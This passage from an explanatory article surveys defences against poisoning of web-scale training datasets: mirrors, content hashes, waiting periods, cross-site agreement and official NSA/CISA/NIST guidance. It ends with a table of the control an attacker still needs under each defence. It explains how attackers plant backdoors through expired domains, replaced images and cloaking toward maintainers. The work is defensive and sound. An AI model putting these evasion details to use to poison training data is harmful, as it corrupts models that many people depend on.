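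If an address on a generic domain returned its image when the maintainer indexed it, the domain had not yet entered the redemption stage, so a stranger could not register it for at least another 35 days. A mirror finished within that time is safe from anyone who registers the domain after it expires and is deleted, but not from hijacked cloud resources, names sold before deletion or country-code domains with shorter recovery periods. The same limit applies to hashes that a maintainer adds after indexing. Maintainers can meet it even for LAION-5B, which ten machines can download in a week. The best option is to keep the file downloaded for indexing, because that leaves no gap between indexing and copying.

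### Two datasets that store their images

Carlini and colleagues think the simplest defence against split-view poisoning would be to distribute a stored copy of the dataset instead of a list of URLs, but they consider this unrealistic for most URL lists because of cost, privacy and legal issues. Their example of a dataset distributed as a stored copy is YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos under various Creative Commons licences.

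Copyright was not an obstacle for *Public Domain 12M*, so its makers could archive the images. They collected about 38 million from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature website iNaturalist, and kept 12.4 million. They archived the images mainly for stability, because other people can change what an open link returns and the maintainers would otherwise have to monitor every link. They also cite a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later.

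One dataset's creators waited two weeks between reading an image's description on Wikimedia Commons or iNaturalist and downloading the image, so that moderators could review new uploads. A malicious upload therefore has to stay up for those two weeks to enter the dataset. The wait gives less protection against an attacker who replaces an old image just before the download. Downloading the image first and checking two weeks later whether the site still had the same file would guard against both attacks.

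*Public Domain 12M* has another, probably unintended, protection because a model wrote its captions from the downloaded images. If an attacker had replaced an apple with a dog before the download, the model would most likely have written a caption about a dog. The attack on LAION-400M depended on pairing a picture with unrelated captions, so it would fail here unless the picture also made the captioning model write a wrong caption.

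Central storage also makes corrections easier. Any user can flag an image in *Public Domain 12M*, which hides it immediately until reviewers restore it or replace it with a similar one. The maintainers record changes to each item, so a researcher can tell which version an earlier experiment used.

### What a mirror costs

Mirroring brings back the copyright and privacy problems that maintainers avoid by publishing only a list of URLs. For example, if a person gets a photograph deleted from its host, the mirror keeps distributing it until the mirror's maintainer removes it too.

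Storage and traffic are expensive too. LAION-5B takes up 240 terabytes, so the images in LAION-2B-en would proportionally take up about 95 terabytes. Serving them to seven clients a month, the measured minimum, would require sending about 670 terabytes a month. A URL list spreads that load over millions of hosts.

A mirror also concentrates the risk. An attacker who gets into its storage account can replace every image, whereas $60 worth of expired domains might cover 0.01% of a list. The attacker could need control only until the next client downloads the mirror. The maintainer should publish signed hashes somewhere that the same account can't change. Strict checks would reject few legitimate files, because nobody has a reason to resize or re-encode the stored copies. The maintainer also has to keep the account and bucket names for as long as anyone uses the dataset, because an attacker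 can take over an abandoned mirror like any other abandoned bucket.

### Agreement between independent sites

None of these methods provides a trusted original for a general web crawl, because nobody vetted the pages before the crawler copied them. For such data, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites.

Requiring agreement between sites protects mainly against attackers who control pages briefly. Suppose the developer requires three sites to agree, and the crawler visits each page once in 30 days, at independent random times. If an attacker controls one page on each site for a single day, the chance that the crawler visits all three that day is 1 in 27,000, compared with 1 in 30 for one page. With 15 days of control, the chance rises to 1 in 8. An attacker who owns the websites can keep the pages online for the full 30 days,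 which makes all three visits certain, and only needs three times as many pages, or 750 instead of 250 for the gibberish backdoor.

Deciding which sites are independent is also hard. A network of imitation news sites can publish the same text under hundreds of domains, and a comment campaign can place it on blogs with different owners. In both cases the poison may look better confirmed than genuine writing, most of which appears in only one place. The orchard's photograph would fail the test because no other website has it. The rule seems more useful for widely copied material, such as product photographs, than for ordinary web text. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to future work because those details depend on how a developer processes the data.

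### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the National Security Agency (NSA), is the most relevant official advice. It describes both split-view and frontrunning poisoning as viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data. The NSA wrote it with CISA (the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

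Much of the guidance follows Carlini and colleagues in recommending hash checks against split-view poisoning, random snapshot order or a review period against frontrunning, and agreement between sites for web crawls. Against frontrunning, it also recommends any other reasonable method that lengthens the time an attacker must keep control. It advises organisations that lack the resources to examine crawled data not to use such data until some form of trust infrastructure exists.

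It also recommends that maintainers periodically download the listed data again and remove or flag any changed data they can't confirm is clean. If a maintainer did this every month, an attacker who took over an address at a random time would have 15 days on average before the next check, long enough to poison five downloads at a rate of 10 a month. The attacker could avoid detection for longer by serving the original image to the maintainer and the replacement to everyone else. The maintainer would also have many changes to review, since most of the surviving CC-3M images had changed within five years.

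For data a client already holds, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only database whose certificate the client verifies before each training run. This protects the copy from later tampering, but it would also preserve a poisoned image that arrived during the download. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but this certification has limited value while nobody keeps a collection of known poisoned images.

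Other official documents are less specific. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports on a paper that tells organisations to quarantine and test outside data before moving it into internal systems. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards institute NIST, extends supplier checks to the provenance and integrity of data, according to the National Law Review. NIST has since renamed the project, and NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile* describes working sessions on it in spring 2026.

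*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence community research programme, concludes that no single organisation can fully vet public datasets and that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved. These conclusions are a reason to act against poisoning before training. The paper recommends combining careful data sourcing with checks on where models come from and monitoring after deployment.

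### The control an attacker still needs

The table assumes that clients use each defence properly and that it is the only one in place.

| Defence | What the attacker must still control | When |
|---|---|---|
| None, for a URL list | The listed addresses | While a client downloads |
| Registration-date filter | Listed addresses on domains with an unchanged registration date, for example through a hijacked subdomain or bucket | While a client downloads |
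| Periodic checks by the maintainer | The listed addresses | While a client downloads, between two checks |
| Perceptual hashes | The listed addresses, with pictures altered to match | While a client downloads |
| Content hashes made at indexing | The listed addresses, returning the same file throughout | From indexing until a client downloads |
| Content hashes made later | The listed addresses, returning the same file throughout | From the hashing until a client downloads |
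| Signed list without content hashes | The listed addresses, or the maintainer's key and the place that serves the list | While a client downloads the images, or the list |
| Public log without content hashes | The listed addresses | While a client downloads |
| Mirror that keeps the files from indexing | The original hosts, or the mirror's storage | At indexing, or while a client downloads the mirror |
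| Later mirror, unchecked | The original hosts, or the mirror's storage | When the mirror's maker downloads, or while a client does |
| Later mirror, checked once against hashes from indexing | The original hosts, returning the same file throughout, or the mirror's storage | From indexing until the mirror's maker downloads, or while a client downloads the mirror |
| Random snapshot order | The article's text, for long enough to have a good chance of capture | During the snapshot, which takes about a day |
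| Snapshot held for a day | Text that trusted editors don't revert | From the copying until the hold ends |
| Agreement between *k* sites | Matching content on *k* sites that appear independent | At the crawler's visit to each site |
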